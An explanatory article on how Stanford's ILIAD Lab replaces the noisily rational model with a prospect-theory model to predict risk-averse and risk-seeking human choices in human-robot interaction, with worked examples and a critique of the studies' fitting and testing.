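# How Stanford's ILIAD Lab models irrational and risk-aware people in human-robot interaction

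## Why a robot needs a model of how people choose

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working among people, such as cars on shared roads or robot arms at a shared table. These machines have to choose their actions partly based on what the people nearby are about to do. Their designers therefore give them a model of human choice, which takes in a person's situation and returns a probability for each thing the person might do next. Some designers have assumed that people always pick the best available action, and others that people aim for the best action but sometimes miss. Computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh's ILIAD Lab at Stanford University has explored another possibility, that people depart from the best action in a consistent direction when outcomes are uncertain, and that a robot can plan for this.

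*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), the central paper of this work, begins with an autonomous car at a junction, waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic with no signal to hold that traffic back. A human driver is approaching in the oncoming lane on a yellow light. The autonomous car can turn if the driver is going to brake, but it should wait if the driver is going to speed up to make the light, because turning would then lead to a collision. The right move depends on the driver's decision, so better steering or sharper cameras would not be enough for the car to choose correctly.

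Sadigh's laboratory at Stanford is the Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group, or ILIAD. Its stated mission is to develop "theoretical foundations for human-robot and human-AI interaction". It also develops practical algorithms for robots that coordinate with people, compete with them or influence them. According to Stanford HAI's *How Do You Build a Better Robot?* (2022), Sadigh draws on psychology and behavioural economics as well as computer science. The 2020 paper takes its model of people from behavioural economics. Four of its six authors (Minae Kwon, Erdem Bıyık, Dylan Losey and Sadigh) were at Stanford; Aditi Talati and Karan Bhasin were at high schools. According to Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* page, the paper appeared in March 2020 at HRI, the ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction, and won an honourable mention. The team also presented it at a workshop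 on cooperative AI in December 2021.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a robot can use a model of human choice, prediction and inference. In prediction, the robot assumes it knows what the person wants and works out what they will probably do, as the waiting car must. In inference, the robot watches what the person does and infers what they want, as when a robot arm sees a hand drift to the left and concludes that the person is after the left-hand cup. The same formula is usually used for both, so an error in it can make both the predictions and the inferences wrong.

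### Expected reward and suboptimal choice

To rank actions with uncertain outcomes, a designer needs a single number for each action. The usual number is the expected reward: take each possible outcome, multiply its reward by its probability, and add up the results. For an action *a* with K possible outcomes,

R(a) = p₁·R₁(a) + p₂·R₂(a) + … + p_K·R_K(a).

Kwon and colleagues introduce their subject with a choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, with nothing otherwise. People tend to take the sure $100, although the gamble has a higher expected reward (0.8 × $130 = $104). The paper calls this choice suboptimal, meaning only that another available action had a higher expected reward. The choice is also risk-averse, because the person gives up some expected reward for a surer result. A risk-seeking person takes a gamble whose expected reward is below that of a safer option.

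The driver at the yellow light might be risk-seeking. Kwon and colleagues give the driver a 95% chance of making the light. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the time saved by getting through is worth 10 points and the penalty for running the red light is 500. Accelerating then has an expected reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5 points, compared with zero for braking. A driver who accelerates anyway has chosen suboptimally, even though they will make the light 19 times in 20.

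Economists would not necessarily call the person who takes the $100 irrational. In expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, a rational agent maximises expected utility, and utility need not be proportional to money. If someone's utility is the square root of the dollars, the sure $100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 9.1, so the sure sum is the rational choice for that person. Kwon and colleagues measure optimality in the stated dollars or points, and "suboptimal" should be read only in that sense.

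People also fail to choose the best action because choosing takes effort. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that to maximise expected reward, a person must attach a definite payoff to every outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently and know the probabilities. He found no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity, and proposed that they simplify the problem. A house seller settles on an acceptable price and judges each offer only by whether it reaches that price. A chess player looks for a line that leads to a clearly won position rather than grading every position on a scale. Simon tried the chess procedure on two middle-game positions and estimated that it cut about 10²⁴ legal continuations to fewer than 100. He later used the term bounded rationality for the general idea that people choose as well as their limited time, knowledge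 and computing power allow.

### The noisily rational model

Robotics has mostly represented these limits in a much simpler way than Simon did, as random noise around the best choice. The noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability that a person takes action *a* as

P(a) = exp(θ·R(a)) / Σ exp(θ·R(a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. The numerator is a score that grows exponentially with expected reward, and the denominator rescales the scores so that the probabilities add up to one. The number θ, which is zero or more, is the rationality coefficient (many papers write it as β). At θ = 0 all scores are equal and the modelled person picks at random. As θ grows, the best action takes a larger and larger share, and in the limit the person never errs.

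The formula behaves sensibly when rewards are certain. If someone chooses between a guaranteed $100 and a guaranteed $130, and θ is 0.05, the scores are exp(5) ≈ 148 and exp(6.5) ≈ 665. The model therefore gives the larger sum a probability of 665/813, or about 82%. Doubling θ to 0.1 raises that to 95%. This plausibly describes a person who wants more money but occasionally misreads the offer. However, the value of θ is meaningful only relative to the unit of reward. If the same offers were expressed in cents, θ would have to be 0.0005 to give the same 82%. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) points out that choice data can reveal only the product of θ and the reward scale. A designer who reuses a fitted θ in another task therefore has to make sure that both tasks use the same reward scale.

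Kwon and colleagues attribute the model's popularity to its simplicity, and the designer has only one number to fit. Models that learn human behaviour directly from examples make fewer assumptions, but they usually need much more data. The formula also gives every action some probability, so a robot inferring a person's goal will not permanently rule one out because of a single odd movement.

The exponential also has a mathematical justification. Under the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their rewards. Pitis shows that when there are three or more actions, no other formula has this property and also makes better actions more likely. The probability ratio of *a* to *c* equals the ratio of *a* to *b* times the ratio of *b* to *c*, while the corresponding reward differences add. Only an exponential turns sums into products in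 this way. Pitis offers this as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, so it is not evidence that people choose this way.

The model is still commonly used. Pitis calls it the default account of random choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot uses it to infer which goal a person is steering towards, with a reward that counts progress to the goal and subtracts effort. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it to forecast where a nearby person will move. The robot in that paper treats the rationality coefficient as an unknown that may change, and a low value can also represent low confidence in the model.

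The property that makes the Boltzmann formula unique is also a drawback. The ratio between two actions' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options, so adding near-copies of one action lowers the predicted probability of the alternatives. Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 online participants, who chose routes across a small grid. One group saw two equally short routes, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, along with a poor route through it, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it fell only to 41%.

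Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, divides each route's score by a measure of how many similar routes surround it. It predicted 47.5%, and their test found no significant difference between that figure and the result, although with 37 people in the group it could have missed a modest one. Anyone who builds such a model therefore makes a substantive assumption just by deciding which actions to list separately.

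### Why no value of θ makes the worse option likelier

Risk exposes a different weakness, and a choice between two options is enough to show it. In one of Kwon and colleagues' tasks, a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earns 20 points for certain. A tower that is quicker to build but unstable earns 105 points if it stands and nothing if it falls, and it falls 80% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, one more than the stable tower's. The noisily rational model gives the stable tower the probability

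P(stable) = exp(20θ) / (exp(20θ) + exp(21θ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ)),

where the last step divides top and bottom by exp(20θ). Since θ is never negative, exp(θ) is at least 1, the denominator is at least 2, and the probability can never exceed one half.

| θ | Stable tower (20 points) | Unstable tower (21 points expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |
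| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The same holds for any pair of actions and any rewards. If R(a) is lower than R(b), then P(a)/P(b) = exp(−θ·(R(b) − R(a))), which is at most 1. Kwon and colleagues explain in a post for the Stanford AI Lab blog that no value of θ makes a suboptimal action the most likely one under the model. LESS doesn't change this in the two-tower case, because the two options are equally similar to each other and its correction cancels. But when Kwon and colleagues gave people this choice, most chose the stable tower.

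Fitting the model to such people gives a misleading answer. Suppose that 80% of a group take the sure 20 points. Raising θ above zero lowers the probability the model gives to the majority's choice, which worsens the fit. The best available value is therefore θ = 0, at which the model gives both options equal probability. A designer who looked only at θ would conclude that these people choose at random, even though 80% of them made the same choice.

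Letting θ fall below zero doesn't help either. A value of about −1.4 would reproduce the 80%, but it would also predict that 80% of the group prefer a sure 20 points to a sure 21. The formula uses only an action's expected reward, so it assigns the same probability to a guaranteed 21 points as to a gamble that averages 21.

At the junction, a wrong prediction could cause a crash. In the earlier illustrative figures, accelerating is 15.5 points worse than braking. With θ at 0.5, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 2,300 that the driver accelerates. If the car's designers count a collision as 1,000 times as bad as waiting, the car should turn whenever that chance is below 1 in 1,000, so it turns. A prediction of even odds would have kept it waiting. For a driver who habitually runs yellow lights, the model's estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

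The proof depends on which quantity the formula uses as R(a), and expected reward is only one option. Kwon and colleagues kept the exponential rule but replaced expected reward with a quantity from cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities.

### The paper's place in the lab's work

With this change, Kwon and colleagues departed from a model that the lab had relied on. Since 2017, Sadigh had published on preference learning, in which a robot works out what someone wants by asking them to choose between possible behaviours. Kwon and colleagues list three of the lab's studies, all published in 2019, among those that use the noisily rational model. One of them, *Asking Easy Questions*, is about choosing questions that people can answer easily.

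The US National Science Foundation funded a project on the same theme from July 2022 to June 2025. Sadigh led the Stanford part. Negar Mehr held the partner award at the University of Illinois (CPS-VO, *Collaborative Research*). The project covered risk-aware planning for machines such as autonomous cars and quadcopters. One of the three aims in the CPS-VO abstract for Sadigh's award was a "computationally efficient and empirically supported framework" for risk-awareness in human decisions. Kwon and colleagues had earlier described their own method in almost the same words.

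*CPS*, Mehr and Sadigh's poster for the project, lists new algorithms for modelling human decisions under uncertainty among the project's results. The poster's chart of human choices has the same conditions as the 2020 driving survey and seems to come from it. Beside the chart is an extract from a paper on planning among several risk-aware agents. That paper reports tests in a driving simulator but leaves interaction with human players to future work, noting that it would require a human model.

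As of July 2026, most of the later titles on Stanford ILIAD's publication list concern robot learning: imitation from demonstrations, large models that turn images and instructions into movement, and ways of collecting training data. A few from 2021 and 2022 deal with the related problem of demonstrators with uneven skill. None of the titles after March 2020 mentions risk-aware models of people, though the papers themselves may discuss them.

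## Building a model of a person who faces risk

Kwon and colleagues build their risk-aware model of a person on cumulative prospect theory, a mathematical description of how people value gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* from a theory they had published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and losses count for more than equal gains. People also replace each outcome's probability with a decision weight, which is usually too high for rare outcomes and too low for likely ones.

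### From a list of outcomes to a predicted choice

The designer starts by listing the possible outcomes of each action, from best to worst, with their probabilities and rewards. For the unstable tower, the outcomes are 105 points with probability 0.2 and zero points with probability 0.8.

The model then converts each reward R into a perceived value:

v(R) = R^α if R is zero or more,

v(R) = −λ·(−R)^β if R is negative.

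The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1 and control how quickly the impact of further gains and losses shrinks. If α is 0.88, $200 is worth about 1.84 times as much to the person as $100, rather than twice as much. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2.25 and the two exponents are equal, losing $100 weighs 2.25 times as heavily as gaining $100. A λ below 1 describes someone who cares more about gains than losses.

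Probabilities go through a separate function. For gains it is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and for losses, w⁻(p) has the same form with δ in place of γ. If γ is 1, the function leaves probabilities unchanged. Lower values flatten the middle of the curve, so that the person responds less to differences between moderate probabilities. The table uses the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69.

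| True probability | Weight if a gain | Weight if a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The theory is "cumulative" because it applies this function to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Suppose a gamble pays 105 points with probability 0.2, 20 points with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The weight on 105 points is w⁺(0.2), or 0.26. The weight on 20 points is w⁺(0.5) − w⁺(0.2), or 0.16, and the weight on nothing is the remaining 0.58. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and works upwards. The 1979 theory transformed each probability separately, so it could rank a gamble above another that was better in every respect.

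Kwon and colleagues allow γ to take any value from 0 to 1, but when γ is very low, the weight can fall as the probability rises. At γ = 0.25, w⁺(0.1) is 0.101 and w⁺(0.3) is 0.099, so an outcome can receive a negative weight. Keeping both γ and δ above about 0.3 avoids this. The function is also unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. Tversky and Kahneman found that it approximated their data well between 5% and 95%, and noted that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Many of the accidents that robot designers worry about have probabilities far below 5%.

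Kwon and colleagues next add a step that is not in the 1992 theory. They divide each weight by the sum of the action's weights, so that the weights add up to one. This generally changes the weights when an action could bring either a gain or a loss. It changes nothing when the outcomes are all gains or all losses, because those weights already add up to one.

This step can change which action has the higher perceived value. For example, a person might choose between a sure $10 and an even chance of winning $100 or losing $25. With the 1992 medians, the original theory gives the sure sum a perceived value of 7.6 and the gamble 6.9. The gamble's weights add up to 0.87, and dividing by that total raises its value to 7.8, above that of the sure sum. Parameters estimated without this step can therefore give different predictions in Kwon and colleagues' version.

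Finally, the model multiplies each perceived value by its normalised weight π and adds up the results:

R_CPT(a) = π₁·v(R₁) + π₂·v(R₂) + … + π_K·v(R_K).

This total replaces expected reward in the exponential formula. The two may rank actions differently, so a suboptimal action can now be the most likely one. When α, β, λ, γ and δ all equal 1, the model is identical to the noisily rational model.

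### Two gambles worked through

The following calculations, which appear in neither paper, apply Kwon and colleagues' formulas with the 1992 medians for gains (α = 0.88, γ = 0.61). The first compares $100 for sure with an 80% chance of $130. The sure $100 has a perceived value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The $130 has a perceived value of about 72.5 and a weight of 0.607, so the gamble is worth about 44.0. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the sure $100, as they tend to do. It does so mainly because of the weight, since with an undistorted probability of 0.8 the gamble would be worth about 58.0, slightly more than the sure $100.

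The same parameters predict the wrong choice in the cup-stacking task. The perceived value is about 14.0 for the stable tower's 20 points and about 60.1 for the unstable tower's 105 points. The formula gives the 20% chance of earning those 105 points a weight of 0.261, which reduces their value to about 15.7. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, but most of Kwon and colleagues' participants chose the stable one. The formula overweights a chance as small as 20%, which makes the gamble look better than it is.

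Small changes to the parameters reverse this prediction. The model predicts that people will choose the stable tower if α falls below about 0.81 with γ unchanged, or if γ rises above about 0.85 with α unchanged. A designer who adopts cumulative prospect theory must therefore still fit the parameters to people's choices before the robot can use it to predict what its partner will do. A single choice problem isn't enough to determine which parameter to change.

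### Choices with later consequences

In the tower and money examples, each action leads directly to a reward. In longer tasks, an action leads to a new situation, and its worth depends on what the person can do from there. Kwon and colleagues represent this with a value function, which gives the total reward that a person can expect from a situation s onwards:

V(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s′) + d·V(s′)].

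Here s′ is the next situation, E is an average over everything that might happen, and d makes later rewards count for less. (The paper writes d as γ, the letter it also uses for probability weighting.) A computer can find V by starting with rough guesses and applying the equation repeatedly until the values barely change.

The designer then lists the situations that each action could lead to, with their probabilities, and uses V(s′) where the simpler model has a reward. The rest of the procedure stays the same. V(s′) has to include any reward for the step itself, because the paper's formula for choosing an action has no separate term for it. The probabilities also have to account for what the robot might do. The modelled person can hold specific expectations about the robot or treat all its actions as equally likely.

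This extension makes the questionable assumption that people misjudge the risks of their current move but value the future as if they will never misjudge a risk again. The assumption comes from the equation for V, which uses true probabilities and assumes the best choice at every later step. If people anticipate their own later caution or recklessness, the designer would need to build the distortions into V as well.

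### Choosing the parameters

The quickest option is to use published values. The 1992 medians came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. Tversky and Kahneman called estimating such a complex model "problematic" and focused on the general pattern of choices, offering the medians as a compact description of their data.

Larger reviews have since found somewhat different averages. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates of loss aversion and found a mean λ of 1.955, compared with 2.25 in 1992. For the other parameters, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*. Their average curvature for gains corresponds to an α of about 0.67. With that value and γ still at 0.61, the stable tower is worth about 7.4 and the unstable one about 5.9, so the model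 now predicts that a person will choose the stable tower.

That success doesn't justify using the newer average everywhere. Imai and colleagues found very large differences between studies. The study characteristics they recorded explained about half of the variation in curvature and only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity to probability. The best predictor was the method of measurement. Studies that asked people to compare a gamble with a list of alternatives found less curvature than studies that offered a choice between two options. The 1992 experiment used lists of sure amounts, whereas a robot's partner usually picks an action. This may partly explain why 0.88 is too high for the cup task, although the review can't establish that the method caused the difference in curvature.

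A designer can instead fit the model to choices from people doing the robot's own task. Kwon and colleagues did this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which samples parameter values more often when they make the observed choices more likely. They fitted the model to a group's combined choices in the driving and online cup-stacking studies, and to each player separately in a maze game described in the appendix. A group fit needs few choices from each person and may be enough for a car that encounters each driver once. A personal fit is more attractive for a robot that works with the same person every day.

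Some evidence suggests that fitting a model to each person can be worth the effort. In *Cognitive models of risky choice*, Glöckner and Pachur (2012) weighed the benefit of measuring individual differences against the danger of overfitting, where a model fits noise in the data and then predicts new choices badly. They fitted models to people's choices between gambles in two sessions a week apart. Parameters fitted to each individual predicted choices better than fixed parameters did.

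*Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014) reanalysed data from 64 people who each made 138 choices per session. It compared fitting each person separately with a hierarchical method, which fits everyone together and pulls unusual estimates towards the group average. The hierarchical estimates changed less between sessions, but they gave no higher probability to the choices people made in the second session. The method would probably help a robot most by giving it a reasonable first estimate for a new partner, which it could adjust as it sees more choices.

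Even with this much data, the parameters were hard to separate. In Scheibehenne and Pachur's group-level estimates, α and θ had a correlation of −0.92. A higher α increases the differences between perceived values, and a lower θ makes the modelled person less responsive to those differences, so the two changes largely cancel. A fitted θ is therefore not a reliable measure of someone's carelessness unless α is considered too. Scheibehenne and Pachur used one exponent for both gains and losses because earlier work had found that separate exponents could badly distort λ. Kwon and colleagues' model has separate exponents, α and β, but setting them equal would be a sensible simplification when data are scarce.

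A person's parameters may also change over time. *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) reports two sets of estimates for 86 people, taken a month apart. The averages were very stable, but a third of the individuals showed significant instability.

Overfitting is a serious risk for a robot because it may see only a few choices. The risk-aware model has six parameters, while the noisily rational model has one. The share of a group choosing the stable tower is a single number, and many combinations of α, γ and θ reproduce it equally well. The cup task also contains no losses, so it provides no information about λ, β or δ. Because the noisily rational model is a special case of the risk-aware one, the best risk-aware fit always matches the fitting data at least as well, so testing whether the extra parameters help requires choices held back from the fit.

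### How much people differ

A pilot study at the University of Melbourne shows why a model fitted to a group may not describe any individual in it. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to move a robot's handle to a target 25 centimetres away within half a second. The robot would either help or push the handle sideways, and a screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each movement, participants could relax or brace. Bracing took effort but made success more likely if the robot pushed.

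Five participants braced almost regardless of how likely a push was, while the other five braced more often as a push became more likely. One participant who always braced explained, "I trust myself more than the robot". A model fitted to all ten would predict a moderate tendency to brace when a push was unlikely, which would be too low for the first five and too high for the others.

Lin and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each person, with a different weighting function and an added cost of effort. They also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical curve that has two parameters and isn't based on a theory of risk. The two models produced similar curves. The estimated weighting parameters depended considerably on the starting values of the fit, and the researchers concluded that their results did not show prospect theory to be the best model.

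Lin and colleagues suggested that participants underestimated the 10% risk, because those who responded to the odds braced in fewer than 10% of such trials. This would go against the usual finding that people overweight small probabilities. But participants could have braced this rarely without misjudging the risk. In Lin and colleagues' model, success is worth 1 and failure −1, so bracing against a 10% risk improves the expected result by only 0.2. Anyone for whom the effort of bracing outweighs that gain should never brace at those odds.

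In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) found a similarly wide range among 82 people affiliated with a university. Participants imagined shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic and chose among three routes through a store. The quickest took five minutes but passed the largest number of sick people, and the safest took twenty. Over nine trials, some participants always took the quickest route and others always the safest. No one's choices matched the expected-risk calculation every time.

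Scores on a standard questionnaire about risk-taking had almost no relationship with the routes people took, so a robot would learn more from watching its partner than from giving them a questionnaire. UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, a news article about the study, reported that people underestimated their willingness to take risks, but in the paper the average gap between questionnaire scores and preferred routes was close to zero.

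Suresh and colleagues also concluded that prospect theory described people's choices better than expected risk or conditional value at risk, a measure that concentrates on the worst outcomes. But their scoring method guaranteed that prospect theory would do at least as well as the other two. They calculated how far each person's choices were from three patterns: expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive. They scored expected risk by the distance to the first pattern, conditional value at risk by the smaller of the distances to the first two, and prospect theory by the smallest of all three. The study is good evidence that people differ, but it doesn't show that prospect theory predicts what they will do.

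### Odds people are told and odds they learn

Imai and colleagues combined estimates only from studies that told people the odds. A robot's partner more often learns the odds by trying things. Imai and colleagues note that many studies of this kind of learning have found the opposite distortion, in which people give rare outcomes too little weight. One possible reason is that a small sample can easily miss a rare event. For example, someone who builds the unstable tower five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it stand.

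Missing information is probably not the whole explanation. Imai and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Oprea and Vieider gave people full descriptions of the gambles and then let them see sample outcomes. The samples added no new information, but the usual insensitivity to probability disappeared. This suggests that some of the distortion comes from the difficulty of using a stated probability. If so, that part of the distortion may not be a stable feature of the person.

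The difference matters for the cup task, where participants had to learn the odds. Online participants watched five videos of the unstable tower, which stood in only one of them, and laboratory participants had ten practice trials with the robot. If participants gave too little weight to the 20% chance that the tower would stand, that alone could explain a preference for the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues' model can't represent this underweighting because it caps γ at 1. A fit would have to account for the preference another way, such as with a lower α, and might then predict poorly when the odds changed.

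### What the robot needs to know first

To use any of these formulas, the robot needs to know the possible outcomes of the person's actions, along with their probabilities and rewards. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a robot could often learn the probabilities from experience, for example by recording how often the unstable tower falls. But the person acts on their own estimate, which may be quite different from the robot's if the robot has seen a thousand towers and the person has seen five.

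Rewards can be harder to determine. Suresh and colleagues deliberately left the consequences of meeting a sick person vague, so a participant who chose the quick route may have misjudged the odds or been less worried about infection. It is often impossible to tell which from choices alone.

The robot also needs the person's reference point. Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of how people choose one, but the reference point can determine the model's prediction. Suppose a participant in the cup task thinks of the 20 points for the stable tower as already theirs. The unstable tower then offers a 20% chance of gaining 85 points and an 80% chance of losing 20. With all the 1992 medians unchanged, its perceived value falls from 15.7 to about −8.6, against zero for the stable tower, so the model predicts that the participant will choose the stable tower instead.

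## Testing the model and planning with it

Changing a robot's model of human choice helps only if the new model predicts people more accurately and those predictions lead to better actions. Kwon and colleagues tested the model's predictions with a driving survey, an online cup-stacking survey and a maze game. They then tested whether those predictions improved a robot's actions by having people stack cups with a robot arm.

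### What people chose

For the driving survey, Kwon and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants imagined that they were returning a rental car and had reached the yellow light. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%, so accelerating cost $25 or $475 on average. Accelerating had the higher expected reward at 5%, and stopping did at 95%.

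The researchers also varied what participants knew and how long they had. Some questions stated the probability, some described what had happened to earlier drivers (19 of the 380 who accelerated met a red light), and some gave no odds. Participants had eight seconds for each answer in one set of questions and no time limit in the other. Because the timed set always came first, the researchers can't separate the effect of extra time from that of practice.

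Most participants stopped in every condition, even when the light would turn red only 5% of the time. In the 2021 workshop version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues report that 55% to 80% stopped in the conditions that gave odds. With 30 people, a majority near 55% could easily be due to chance, but 80% probably isn't. These drivers were also more cautious than they would have been if they were maximizing expected reward, whereas the risk-seeking driver in the paper's opening example raced the light.

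When one option had a much higher expected reward than the other, participants chose the better one 93% of the time. Kwon and colleagues conclude that whether people choose suboptimally depends most on how close the expected rewards are. A designer may therefore not need to model risk when one action is clearly better.

In the online cup-stacking survey, the expected rewards of the two towers were only one point apart. Fifty people, 36 from Mechanical Turk and 14 from Stanford, chose between the towers, and 42 of them (84%) chose the stable one. If each person had flipped a fair coin, at least 42 would have chosen the stable tower in fewer than one in a million surveys. The noisily rational model can never give the stable tower more than a 50% chance, so this count alone is strong evidence against the model for this task.

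### How closely the models fitted

Kwon and colleagues scored each model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the actual one:

D = Σ p(a)·ln(p(a)/q(a)).

Here p(a) is the share of people who chose action a, and q(a) is the share the model predicted. The divergence is zero when the two match and grows as the difference between them increases. Kwon and colleagues report its logarithm, so a more negative score is better. The table shows the scores that different predictions would receive in the cup survey, where the actual share was 84%.

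| Predicted share choosing the stable tower | KL divergence | Log KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.253 | −1.4 |
| 70% | 0.053 | −2.9 |
| 80% | 0.0053 | −5.2 |
| 83% | 0.00036 | −7.9 |

In the cup survey, the noisily rational model scored −1.3 and the risk-aware model scored −8.7. A model would score −1.3 by predicting that about 49% of people choose the stable tower, so the noisily rational model's prediction was close to an even split. The risk-aware model's score corresponds to an error of less than one percentage point.

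In the driving survey, the average log divergence was −3.3 for the noisily rational model and −5.7 for the risk-aware model, so the risk-aware model's divergence was typically about 11 times smaller. All of the improvement came from the low-risk questions, where most people chose suboptimally. The two models were about equally accurate when the light turned red 95% of the time.

The scores from the two surveys aren't comparable. A coin flip scores −1.4 against an 84% majority but −5.3 against a 55% majority, because 55% is closer to even odds.

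The more serious problem is that Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them. The risk-aware model's best fit was bound to do at least as well on those choices. It scored −8.7 in the cup survey, which is better than a forecaster could expect on new people even if they knew the exact share of the wider population that prefers the stable tower. Random variation in a group of 50 would still produce an average divergence of about 0.01, or −4.6 on the log scale. The model's score therefore shows how closely it can reproduce one group's result, but is little evidence of how well it would predict another's.

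The significance tests don't settle this either. Kwon and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both surveys, but the tests seem to have counted sampled parameter sets instead of people. The researchers drew 30 parameter sets for each model, and their test for the cup survey has 29 degrees of freedom, which is right for 30 pairs of scores but not for 50 participants. The driving test has 239, which fits 30 parameter sets in each of eight conditions, though 30 participants would give the same number. Drawing 300 sets would have made the p-values much smaller with the same participants.

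The fitted curves differ between the two risk levels, so Kwon and colleagues also seem to have fitted the driving conditions separately. In the low-risk case, the model implies that drivers overestimated both the chance of a red light and how bad it would be to run it. In the high-risk case, the model barely distorts either. A more demanding test would use one set of parameters for both risk levels.

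With the 1992 median parameters, Kwon and colleagues' formulas predict that people will stop at a 5% risk if the late fine is between $25 and about $46, and accelerate at a 95% risk if the fine is between about $425 and $475. Someone with these parameters would be cautious about an unlikely ticket but would gamble on avoiding a likely one, provided the two options were close in expected reward. Most participants stopped at both risk levels, and separate fits can't show whether any single set of parameters would explain that.

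The survey contained no group in which most drivers were too aggressive, so Kwon and colleagues simulated such groups. They kept the chance of a red light at 95% and varied the share of simulated drivers who accelerated. The two models did equally well when most drivers stopped, but only the risk-aware model could match the data when most accelerated. The simulation confirms that the risk-aware model can represent reckless drivers as well as cautious ones, but it provides no evidence about real drivers. The noisily rational model's failure follows from its formula.

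### Predicting choices the model had not seen

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the danger of overfitting but point out that both models learned from the same amount of data in every study. But a small dataset can be enough to fit one parameter and far too little to fit six. The researchers tested the models on choices they had not used for fitting in only one case, the maze game in the paper's appendix.

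Seventeen people played two maze games. Each maze had two possible sets of rewards, and the player could see both. The first set applied with 95% probability and the second with 5%. Players had two minutes to reach one of two goals by a shortest route, which left them little time to work out the expected rewards. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each player's moves in one game, then used each model to calculate the probability of that player's moves in the other. The risk-aware model gave the new moves a higher probability overall, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

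In two of the choices, most players took the option with the lower expected reward. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 players chose a 5% chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 on average, over a sure 2. In another choice, 15 players took a nearly certain 0.9 points over a route that usually paid 1.6 but had a 5% chance of paying about 10 points less. The expected reward was 1.1 points for the riskier route and about 0.9 for the safer one.

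Overweighting a 5% chance helps explain both choices, because it makes a rare prize more attractive and a rare loss more worrying. A general dislike of risk would explain only the second. If each case is treated as a single choice, the 1992 medians correctly predict what most players did in both, without being fitted to them. This is better support for prospect theory than either survey provides, although it comes from 17 people and one pair of mazes.

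### From prediction to action

To plan with either model, the robot first calculates the probability of each action that the person might take. It then works out how good each of its own actions would be against each of those possibilities, and averages the results using the probabilities. For a single step, the value of a robot action b is

value(b) = Σ P(a)·r(a, b),

where r(a, b) is the robot's reward if the person does a while the robot does b. The robot takes the action with the highest value. In longer tasks, r also has to include the rewards that the robot can expect later.

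A more accurate prediction matters only if it changes which action the robot chooses. In the driving survey, it probably wouldn't change the car's choice. Between 20% and 45% of participants accelerated when they knew the odds, so a car that gives heavy weight to avoiding a collision should wait even with a perfect prediction. The noisily rational model predicts at least a 50% chance of acceleration in the low-risk case, so a car using that model would wait too. Kwon and colleagues did not test a car that planned with the models, and they based their claim about safer driving on simulated aggressive drivers.

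In cup stacking, the two predictions lead to different actions. The robot, a Fetch with a seven-jointed arm, knew where the cups were and how to stack them, but not which cups its partner would pick up. *Modeling risky humans*, the research team's post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, reports that with the noisily rational model, the robot expected the person to build the unstable tower and immediately reached for the closer cup. If the person wanted the stable tower, they could both reach for the same cup, and the robot then had to undo its move. With the risk-aware model, the robot started on the stable tower.

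Ten members of the Stanford community took part, six of whom had worked with the robot before. Each did five practice trials with each version of the robot, then built one tower with each in recorded trials. The order of the recorded trials varied between participants. People built the stable tower in 75% of the trials. They finished faster with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05), and its gripper travelled a shorter distance.

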